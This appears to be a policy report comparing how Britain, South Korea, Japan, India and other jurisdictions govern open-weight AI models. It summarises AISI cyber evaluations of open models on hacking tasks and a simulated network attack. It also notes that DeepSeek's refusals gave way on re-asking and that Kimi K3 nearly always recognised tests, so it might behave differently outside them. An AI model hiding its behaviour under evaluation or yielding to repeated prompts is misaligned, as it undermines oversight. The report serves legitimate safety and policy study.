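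Kagan's account of how ministries steer companies outside the United States fits China well. Officials consulted the leading developers in private, drafted the rules themselves and kept wide discretion over permits, and none of the companies has publicly threatened to sue. The draft is also partly precautionary, since the ministry justifies it by the harm that terrorists or criminals might do with malicious code, without claiming that an open Chinese model has already caused such harm. Rivalry with the United States and fear of losing technology to foreign buyers would explain most of the other entries equally well.

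The ministries appear not to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the interim registration still applied. Three details of the final text will show how far the government has moved: whether open release keeps its automatic licence, whether the ban on malicious-code technology covers general models, and whether officials may refuse an open release they consider dangerous.

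## Britain: testing open models before deciding on rules

Britain has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act or China's draft export controls. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill, and no British law dealt specifically with publishing a model's weights. Ministers rely on existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose hundred or more technical experts test leading open and closed models.

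### The promised law

In 2023 the Conservative government decided that existing regulators should apply a few shared principles to AI in their own fields. For example, the data protection regulator deals with personal data, and the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices. Existing regulators cover many uses of a model, but no regulator is responsible for deciding whether a developer may publish one.

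Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons, that the government repeated the commitment that year but had not acted on it by October 2026. The government had also not used the powers it had gained to make AI safety regulations, which mainly concerned illegal AI-generated content. The law firm DLA Piper observed in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had twice proposed a bill to create a central AI authority, but it had no provisions on open weights and did not become law.

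Ministers have given several reasons for waiting to legislate. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made training a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, since developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued but are rarely prosecuted. Neither of Narayan's points would stop people in Britain from downloading a model trained abroad.

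Narayan acknowledged this problem in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. His warning applies mainly to closed models, because a developer cannot withhold a model from British customers once it has published the weights. The difficulty with open models is that Britain has little power over the foreign companies that publish the best ones.

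The government has nevertheless looked for narrower powers. In September ministers were considering how to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. But that developer might not know that the energy company existed, and a Chinese developer could ignore a British order. The government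 would have more influence over the energy company.

In mid-November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten remaining gaps in British policy, among them the lack of legal powers to examine models and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot make them act if it disagrees with their safety tests.

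### How AISI measured the lag

AISI's work on open models is meant partly to tell defenders how much time they have. If open models match closed ones after a few months, organisations can use that time to fix their systems before criminals get similar abilities without monitoring or filters. In July 2026 the institute published its first estimate of this delay for hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

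The researchers tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were candidates for the strongest hacking ability when they came out. They gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited a technically minded beginner, eight suited an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest were in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

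The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model tried it ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. For each open model, the researchers then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

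| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older | More than 7 months |

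The headline range of four to seven months therefore reflects the results of GLM-5.2, the better open model, on two different tests, not a statistical margin of error. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall in a network because it plans badly over long periods, even if it knows how to hack. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since the researchers did not put much effort into getting the best out of the open models.

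In AISI's internal tests, the gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it appears to have narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated four to eight months, but that estimate used outside data and covered more than hacking.

Past lags between closed and open models do not necessarily predict future ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its results could not show how soon open models would make the same advance. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, a later model in the same family as Mythos Preview. That gave defenders about seven months after the first Mythos model appeared.

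The study also compared prices, which matter to an attacker who can try many times. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but asking again usually worked.

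### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The two institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

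One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into an attack, earning credit for each stage from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

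The other test, The Last Ones, is an attack on a simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A well-protected company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network has a planted route through it and no defenders watching it. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

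These samples are small. If the 41 flaws were a random selection of similar ones, a model that could fully exploit 7% of such flaws would still score zero about one time in twenty. One success in ten network runs is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The choice of test also matters, since K3 wrote working attacks in Moonshot's own hacking test, which covers other software.

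Either of the two regulators who disagreed about K3.1 Pro in the earlier example could cite the assessment. One could point out that K3 was far weaker than closed models people could already use, and the other that it was clearly stronger than any open model they could download. The agencies reported both comparisons without choosing between them.

### What tests can tell a government about a public model

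Open weights solve AISI's access problem because the institute can run a published model on its own computers, remove its refusals and repeat the tests whenever it likes. Tests of a hosted model are less reliable because the host may add its own filters. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested K3 and found that some of the results on refusals and knowledge reflected the host's behaviour as well as the model's. K3 also nearly always identified the tests as tests, so it might behave differently outside them.

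A test of published weights measures only the version that the evaluators ran. Other people can retrain it, connect it to better tools or let it work for longer. Training made a difference with K3.1 Pro, since the version that Moonshot trained with hacking material did better on the company's test than the one it released. A model that scores poorly in AISI's tests might therefore still do the task after someone modifies it, though a good score does prove that the model can do it. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by fine-tuning a model for attacks themselves, but they cannot try every change that others might make.

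Tests also cannot measure how many criminals will use a model, or how much defenders and businesses will gain from it. After a release, a government can use the results to warn hospitals, set priorities for repairing software or advise against using the model, but not to stop publication. AISI and CAISI published their K3 results four days before the promised release of the weights. That would have been early enough to influence a government with power over Moonshot, but Britain had no such power.

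### Liability under a law from 1987

People harmed by an open model in Britain would have to rely on laws that Parliament did not write with AI in mind. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product pay for injuries even if it was careful. It applies to goods and electricity, but courts have not clearly settled whether downloaded software counts as goods. The Act does not cover damage to business property, so the electricity company in the earlier example could not use it to recover the cost of its equipment.

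The company would have to sue for negligence instead, and English courts rarely hold someone responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. Its customers would probably get nothing for lost trade. In 1972 the Court of Appeal ruled on the case of a steelmaker that lost power when contractors cut a cable. The court awarded it money for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, but not for the profits on later batches it could not make.

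The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in 2025. It warned that nobody might be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, but proposed no solution. The Commission also began reviewing product liability, including whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 suits software and AI, though only Parliament can change the Act.

Parliamentary committees want faster action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists uncertain liability among the problems with existing protections. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's recommendations would require both developers and the organisations that use their models to check for risks. The business committee called current compensation arrangements inadequate. A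 duty on developers would matter most for open weights if it applied before release, but it would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in Britain.

### Trusted experts or nobody to regulate

AISI fits well with Jasanoff's description of Britain as a country that trusts a few experienced people to prove their claims by experiment. In his speech, Narayan defended the same approach by recalling the four factory inspectors the government appointed in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect working children had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Jasanoff's theory would have looked wrong if Britain had written detailed rules for open models before its experts had tested any.

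Other facts fit this pattern less well. AISI ran the K3 tests together with an American agency, so experimenting is not particularly British. Its staff are technical specialists, and Jasanoff associates professional skill more with American ideas of expertise than with British ones. MPs also insisted that ministers accountable to Parliament, not AISI, must decide which risks are acceptable. This is a sensible precaution in Britain, where reassuring expert advice contributed to the mad cow disaster. The agencies' finding that K3 was well behind the best closed models was accurate in July, but it would have been a poor guide to Moonshot's next model.

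A simpler explanation is that Britain has few developers to regulate. Smith points out that it has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company controls its releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. A government that fears losing access has a good reason to avoid strict laws. It may also expect less influence than the EU, whose market is much larger.

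Britain's shortage of frontier developers explains its lack of a binding AI law better than it explains why it created AISI, since Britain could have waited for other countries' test results, as most governments without leading developers do. The shortage also cannot by itself explain why ministers changed their minds about binding rules, because it already existed when Labour promised them in 2024. Dependence on foreign models is a likelier reason, since Reynolds gave it himself. But open models reduce that dependence, which gives the government a reason to welcome them even as AISI reports that they are becoming more dangerous.

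## South Korea, Japan and India: building on open models

Many governments share Britain's worry about losing access to foreign models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of AI projects supported by governments outside the United States and China. In January 2026 it contained 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by a co-author of the index, examines how developers built those 50. Among the 40 teams that disclosed their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and four did both.

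Of the 40, 23 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published. They name base models 36 times in all, including Llama 14 times, Mistral's models seven times, Google's Gemma six times and Alibaba's Qwen five times. Teams have released the new models' weights or promised to in 43 of the 50 projects, and only three projects are clearly closed. The index includes projects with as little as $250,000 of public money, so it is a better guide to how many governments are interested than to how much they can build.

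By August, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) had counted 184 projects in 67 countries. Developers were building about 40% of the model projects from scratch, which CNAS attributes to fear of losing access to foreign suppliers. These models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Weaker models can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, which it did better than Meta's Llama Scout.

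The governments of South Korea, Japan and India all fund models trained from scratch, while many of their countries' developers build on foreign ones. Such governments have an interest in not restricting foreign open weights, publishing their own models for local companies to use, and funding alternatives in case the foreign supply stops. If that interest determines policy, the three countries should have similar rules, but if regulatory tradition matters, their rules should differ in ways that match how each country has governed other industries.

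### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has the strictest law of the three. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, gives the act's aims as protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the layers beneath the act: a decree, then ministry notices, then non-binding guidelines that shape how companies comply. Korean governments often pass a broad framework and leave a ministry to fill in the details.

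In South Korea, a developer has safety duties only if its model meets three conditions, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations, the model must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. The developer must then assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, update the assessment every quarter, and report any safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The conditions and duties are the same whether or not the weights are public.

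The timing makes these duties a weak check on open release. A developer has three months after establishing that a model qualifies to send the ministry its documents, but Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after the model's debut. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* calls the ministry's approach "minimum regulation" and reports that the ministry will generally defer fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life.

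The guidelines are stricter than Europe's about people who modify models. The EU suggests holding modifiers responsible only once they use a third as much computing power as the original training. In South Korea, fine-tuning that changes a model's risk profile can be enough, and removing its refusals surely changes that profile. The hobbyist in the earlier example, who spent $5,000 on the model, might therefore take on a developer's duties if the model was large enough for the Act to cover. But the Act applies only to people in the AI business, so he could argue that he isn't in it.

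Critics attacked the rules from both sides. Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hinder competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). ITIF, an American think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, called compute thresholds blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and argued that officials should judge how AI systems perform. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025).

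Korean civil society has the stronger argument on open models, because the duties don't cover the models that Koreans build on. In September 2025, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily. Kimi K3 is probably below it too, and the Qwen models that Korean developers adapt are much smaller.

### The competition for a Korean model

South Korea's dependence on Chinese models has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports a count by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3% of them were built on a Chinese model, up from 1.2% in 2023. American models were the base for 35.9% and Korean ones for 14.9%. Qwen alone was the base for 864 models. These figures count uploads,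 many of them small experiments, so they reflect what developers find convenient rather than what most Koreans use.

In a survey of 102 small and medium-sized companies, 80.2% named data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. This concern is a stronger reason to avoid a Chinese app than to avoid Chinese weights run on a Korean server. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores until the company changed how it handled data, but did not restrict the weights.

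The South Korean government's main response is a competition to build a national model. In June 2025 the science ministry invited teams to build one with at least 95% of the performance of the best recent models. AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* reported that the teams would release their models as open source. The ministry planned to judge teams on openness, performance and benefit to the wider industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. In August it chose five of the 15 applicants, and The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry praised their plans to let other companies use the models commercially. Openness is thus part of what companies give in return for public chips and data, while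 a Korean company that takes no public money can keep its weights private.

The ministry also wanted models that Koreans had designed and trained themselves, which led to a dispute in January 2026. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) describes accusations against three of the five teams. Critics said Upstage and SK Telecom had used inference code, the software that runs a finished model, from Chinese developers. Both companies replied that such code was separate from the model. Naver Cloud had used the weights of a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. An analysis found a cosine similarity of 99.5% between the two sets of weights, meaning they were almost identical apart from scale.

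Alibaba's licence allowed this, but the ministry still dropped Naver. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) explains that Naver had not trained its model from scratch with newly initialised weights. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said a team could use an existing open model only if it completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data. The ministry wanted proof that Koreans could make a model without relying on someone else's.

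The 95% target soon looked out of reach. Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026) reports that Ryu said in August that officials were discussing whether the programme's scale and format could keep pace with the leading companies. In October he announced a separate project to build a frontier model, starting in 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The original competition will continue with more focus on particular industries. The first services built on its models are due this month, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

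Two Korean scholars question whether the country needs both its national models and a frontier model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national models once a Korean frontier model exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the government should first define its goal, since next year's frontier will differ from today's.

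South Korea's regulatory tradition explains why it has a binding AI law, since a government that cared only about access to foreign models would not have needed one. The country's dependence on those models better explains the law's contents. The ministry set the conditions so high that almost no model meets them, delayed the fines, and put far more effort into replacing foreign models than into regulating them.

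### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Developers in Japan do not need permission to publish a model's weights. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no penalties. It directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance and advice. A headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates AI policy, and voluntary guidelines for businesses supply the detail.

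Japan's ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, requests without legal force that companies usually follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. The method works best on companies that deal with the ministry regularly. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the Cabinet Office asked X, which hosts the chatbot, to improve its safeguards. The operator of a hosted service can do that quickly, but a developer cannot do it for weights it has already published. A Chinese developer with no Japanese business also has little reason to follow the Cabinet Office's requests.

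Dependence on foreign models would also explain leniency, so the Act alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Japan's spending is better evidence of how it regards foreign open models. NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, runs a prize for uses of "domestic" models. Its rules count a model as domestic if a company or university registered and working in Japan trained it from scratch or further trained an existing model from any country. A model made by lighter fine-tuning counts only if the base model is Japanese.

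According to SPRI, a Korean software policy institute, SK Telecom made A.X 4.0 by training Qwen 2.5 further on Korean text. The Korean competition excluded models adapted from foreign ones, but a model made the same way by a Japanese company would qualify as domestic for NEDO's prize.

NEDO also funds such work directly. In one project, the security company Asilla is further training two models based on Qwen3.5 to interpret security camera footage, using its eight million clips of unusual events. Japan also funds models built from scratch, and NEDO lists a project to build an open model of GPT-3's class with strong Japanese. But it treats openness as a choice for each project. ABEJA, another company with NEDO funding, publishes its results but, according to NEDO, keeps private any model trained on its customers' data. This is sensible, since people can sometimes extract training data from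 a model's weights.

Japan and South Korea both have large technology companies and strong manufacturers, but neither has a frontier model, and both import their best open models. South Korea wrote duties and fines into law, while Japan left companies to cooperate. Their regulatory traditions explain this difference better than their market positions do. The difference matters less in practice than it appears to, because neither country's law would have stopped or delayed any open model release so far.

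### India: from permission to existing law

India's regulatory tradition suggests that it would be much stricter than Japan. Until 1991, many ordinary investments there needed a government licence. In 2010, after holding public hearings around the country, the environment minister halted a genetically modified aubergine that the national regulator had already approved. Officials also have wide powers over the internet, which they used in 2020 to block TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps.

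At first India's government treated AI the same way. In March 2024 it told online platforms to get explicit permission before offering Indians AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Startups protested, and a minister said the requirement applied only to large platforms. Two weeks later the government dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels and warnings instead.

The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 went further in that direction. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because its laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime already cover many of the harms. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". They leave room for new rules if gaps appear, and they propose voluntary commitments and a database of incidents. In February 2026 the government used its existing powers to make platforms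 label AI-generated media, but the rule does not cover the developer whose open model produced it. Existing law also offers little help to a victim of someone else's misuse, who would have to persuade a court that releasing the weights was careless.

India's enthusiasm for open models comes partly from its experience with public software. The state built a digital identity system and sponsored a payments network, and private companies built their own services on both. Supporters of open AI want to repeat this. The government would pay once for a model that handles India's 22 official languages, many of which offer foreign companies little profit, and any school, hospital or startup could then adapt it. CNAS counts 11 government-backed AI projects in India, more than in any other country. They include BharatGen, which releases its weights. ZDNet Korea's *인도도 독자 AI 키운다* (2026) reports that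 the startup Soket AI is also working within the government's programme.

The comparison with payments is weaker on safety. The organisation that runs the payments network can block a fraudulent account or fix a flaw for everyone at once, but nobody has that control over a published model. A model also goes out of date within months, so the state would have to keep paying for new ones. These are arguments for combining open weights with a public hosted service, which would give schools and small companies a maintained version.

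India's need for models explains its policy better than its regulatory tradition does. In keeping with that tradition, the government tried to require a licence for AI models, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks when Indian industry objected. It has also welcomed foreign open models while distrusting foreign AI services. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, and within days the IT minister announced that India would host DeepSeek's open models on its own servers.

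### If Washington and Beijing both limit access

For these countries, the most alarming event of 2026 was Washington's decision to block foreign access to Anthropic's Fable, a closed model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June workshop, reports that people abroad worried less about what the model could do than about an American "kill switch". Open models seemed to offer protection against this. Chatham House describes middle powers turning to them to reduce their exposure to foreign law, including a 2018 American act that lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

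Building on open models depends on companies in the United States and China continuing to publish them. Government projects most often built on Meta's Llama, but Meta's AI chief said its newer model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" line for chemical and biological abilities. Consensus Drift notes that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. China's draft export controls favour open release but would require a licence for the newest models. An industry official told the Korea Times that tensions between the United States and China could lead to sanctions on using models from a particular country, or to sudden licence changes, disrupting companies that had built services on those models.

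Open weights protect a country well against a sudden cut-off, but less well against a gradual one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, Korean and Indian developers would still have K3.1 Pro, but a year later they would be competing with rivals who had much better closed models. How much this matters depends on the use. The memo distinguishes uses for which a "good enough" model will do, such as translation or customer service, from those that need a frontier model. According to the memo, many governments have not worked out which of their plans fall into each group.

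Building a model at home removes only part of a country's dependence on American technology. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that national data centres shift a country's exposure from one layer of that technology to another. South Korea's frontier project, for example, allots 3.9 trillion of its 4.7 trillion won to 10,000 Nvidia chips, a purchase Washington could block. *$100B sovereign AI boom*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes India as building its national models on American cloud services.

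The alternatives are difficult too. Middle powers could agree on common standards and pool their purchasing power to support open models independent of both Washington and Beijing. According to the Stanford memo, such a coalition would struggle to hold together, and Washington might undermine it by offering its members separate deals. Countries could instead bargain for guaranteed access with something American companies want, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. But this leverage may work only once, because AI suppliers would then look elsewhere for those resources. CNAS advises Washington to make access more predictable, arguing that even close allies will not accept complete dependence.

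The memo also found that cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI agents rarely come up in debates about AI sovereignty. Many governments consider them remote compared with lost jobs, high prices and subordination to a foreign power. The memo suggests this could change once widely available models cause serious harm across borders.

This has already begun to change in South Korea. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the country needed its own frontier model partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. The ministry supported the earlier national models on the understanding that other companies could use them freely. If the new project succeeds, the government will be an investor in a model that may be good enough at hacking to make publishing its weights dangerous, and it will have to decide whether to apply the same policy.

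## How well regulatory culture explains the cases

Regulatory tradition explains the difference between South Korea and Japan better than commercial interest does, but commercial interest better explains the Indian case. Anyone can pick examples that favor either explanation, so a fair comparison needs to test every theory on the same cases.

### Two rival explanations

The main rival explanation is market position, often put as "leaders close, followers open". A company with the best model can charge for access and loses that income if it gives the weights away. A company that is behind can attract users, staff and outside developers by publishing, as DeepSeek did. If governments follow their companies' interests, the leading country should discourage open release, and the countries behind it should promote it or leave it alone. A leading country that promotes open models would count against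 the theory. The United States leads by most measures. It has the best closed models, and CaixaBank Research, part of a Spanish bank, estimates from Epoch AI data that it has two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 20% for China.

The other alternative explanation is security competition. On this view, governments treat powerful models much as they treat weapons technology, so they keep their own models from rival countries and avoid relying on those countries' models. Their rules should therefore depend on which country a model comes from and which country would receive it. A government that allows the open release of its country's strongest model weights, or welcomes a rival country's weights at home, would be evidence against this theory.

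These two explanations are hard to separate in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used the contest with China to argue for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety rules. An official who cites China may therefore fear it, or may be repeating an argument that is useful to a company.

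### Scores for seven jurisdictions

The table gives a theory 2 if it predicted a government's main choices on open models, 1 if it was partly right, and 0 if the government did something quite different. A dash means the theory makes no prediction. The precaution column uses Vogel's claim that Europe is now the more cautious side, the liability column Kagan's account of lawsuits, and the public reasoning column Jasanoff's comparison of national styles.

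| | Precaution | Liability and courts | Public reasoning | Market position | Security competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1: left open weights alone, but restricted two closed models before the EU restricted any | 1: fear of lawsuits shapes proposals, but the testing framework came from private talks | 1: each side accuses the other of bias, but the main test is secret | 0: the leader promotes open models | 1: barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, but not from published weights |
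| European Union | 2: duties are stricter than federal American ones and rest on foreseeable harm | 2: companies helped to shape a code of practice | 1: most rules depend on how a developer made a model, but some depend on its abilities | 1: the exemption suits Mistral, but does not cover the strongest models | 0: same duties for American, Chinese and European developers |
| China | – | 2: ministries consult companies privately and keep wide discretion | – | 2: encouraged open release while behind, drafted controls as the gap narrowed | 1: would control transfers abroad, but promises quick permission for open release |
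| Britain | 0: no duties for open models, despite the mad cow scandal | 2: relies on voluntary access | 2: trusted experts test models before Parliament legislates | 1: no leading developer and no law, but this does not explain AISI | 1: seeks powers over foreign AI companies, but leaves Chinese weights alone |
| South Korea | – | 2: a ministry fills in a broad law and delays the fines | – | 1: funds open models, but also passed a binding law | 1: wants a frontier model partly for cybersecurity, but leaves Chinese weights alone |
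| Japan | – | 2: guidance without penalties | – | 2: no limits on foreign weights | 0: counts some models adapted from Chinese ones as domestic |
| India | – | 1: companies changed a rule by protest, but Indian courts are active in other disputes | – | 2: welcomes foreign weights and funds its own | 0: hosts DeepSeek's models, although it banned TikTok |
| Total | 3 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 4 of 6 | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

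Kagan's theory has the highest score, but its test was the easiest. It predicts how officials and companies deal with each other, and predicts little about whether officials will restrict open release. No rule in these seven jurisdictions has yet blocked an open release, so developers had little reason to sue, whatever their national habits. A harder test will come when a government outside the United States blocks a release and the developer has to decide whether to sue.

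Market position is a better predictor than security competition of whether governments restrict open weights, but it fails on the largest case, the United States. Its defenders could answer that the United States trails China in open models and so, as a follower in that market, should promote them. That would raise the American score to 2 and the total to 11 of 14. But if defenders may choose the relevant market after seeing the policy, no policy could prove the theory wrong. The theory also does not specify whose interests count, which matters because American companies took opposite sides over open weights in July 2026.

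The security competition theory scores badly mainly because governments treat apps and weights differently, as India did with DeepSeek. But it best explains two of the most dramatic steps, the American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models and the Chinese draft controls. Rivalry may strongly influence decisions when officials are alarmed but have little effect otherwise.

### Changes that lasting habits do not explain

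A regulatory habit that has lasted for decades cannot by itself explain why US policy on AI models changed so quickly. The Biden administration's rule on exporting closed weights lasted four months. Between October 2023 and June 2026, the US government moved from reporting requirements and export rules to promoting open models, and then blocked foreign access to two closed ones.

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that three days after President Trump's June order on testing, he replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI with one that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster. By July the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest closed models, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic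 and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that two incompatible stories drove these decisions. People who worry mainly about safety want to slow development through global rules, which would have to include China. People who worry mainly about the AI race want American companies to go faster, but their talk of national security also encourages the government to exclude foreigners and license American developers. The article describes Washington's choice as "review and license or let her rip". Washington tried both within a few weeks, which a single national culture cannot explain.

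The record is therefore evidence against the claim that Americans simply dislike regulating AI. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they distrust rules requiring official permission to publish, since neither administration restricted published weights.

China seems to have changed its mind even faster, though the change was less sudden than the dates suggest. President Xi praised open source in a speech on 17 July 2026, and the ministries published their draft controls on 16 October. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reports in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, before the speech. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told the account that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry advanced. The account has an interest in denying a reversal, but the July talks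 about limiting overseas access, which AsiaOne also mentioned, suggest that it is right about the timing.

Officials were therefore writing controls while their president praised openness. The doctrine of balancing development and security is too vague to explain the timing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues more specifically that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, and that the balance between control and growth depends on how strong the leaders believe China to be. If that is right, the leaders should tighten control once they feel confident. The paper came out fifteen months before the draft, so Singer and Sheehan could not have fitted the theory to it. The theory also fits how analysts quoted by Global Times defended the draft, saying that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own.

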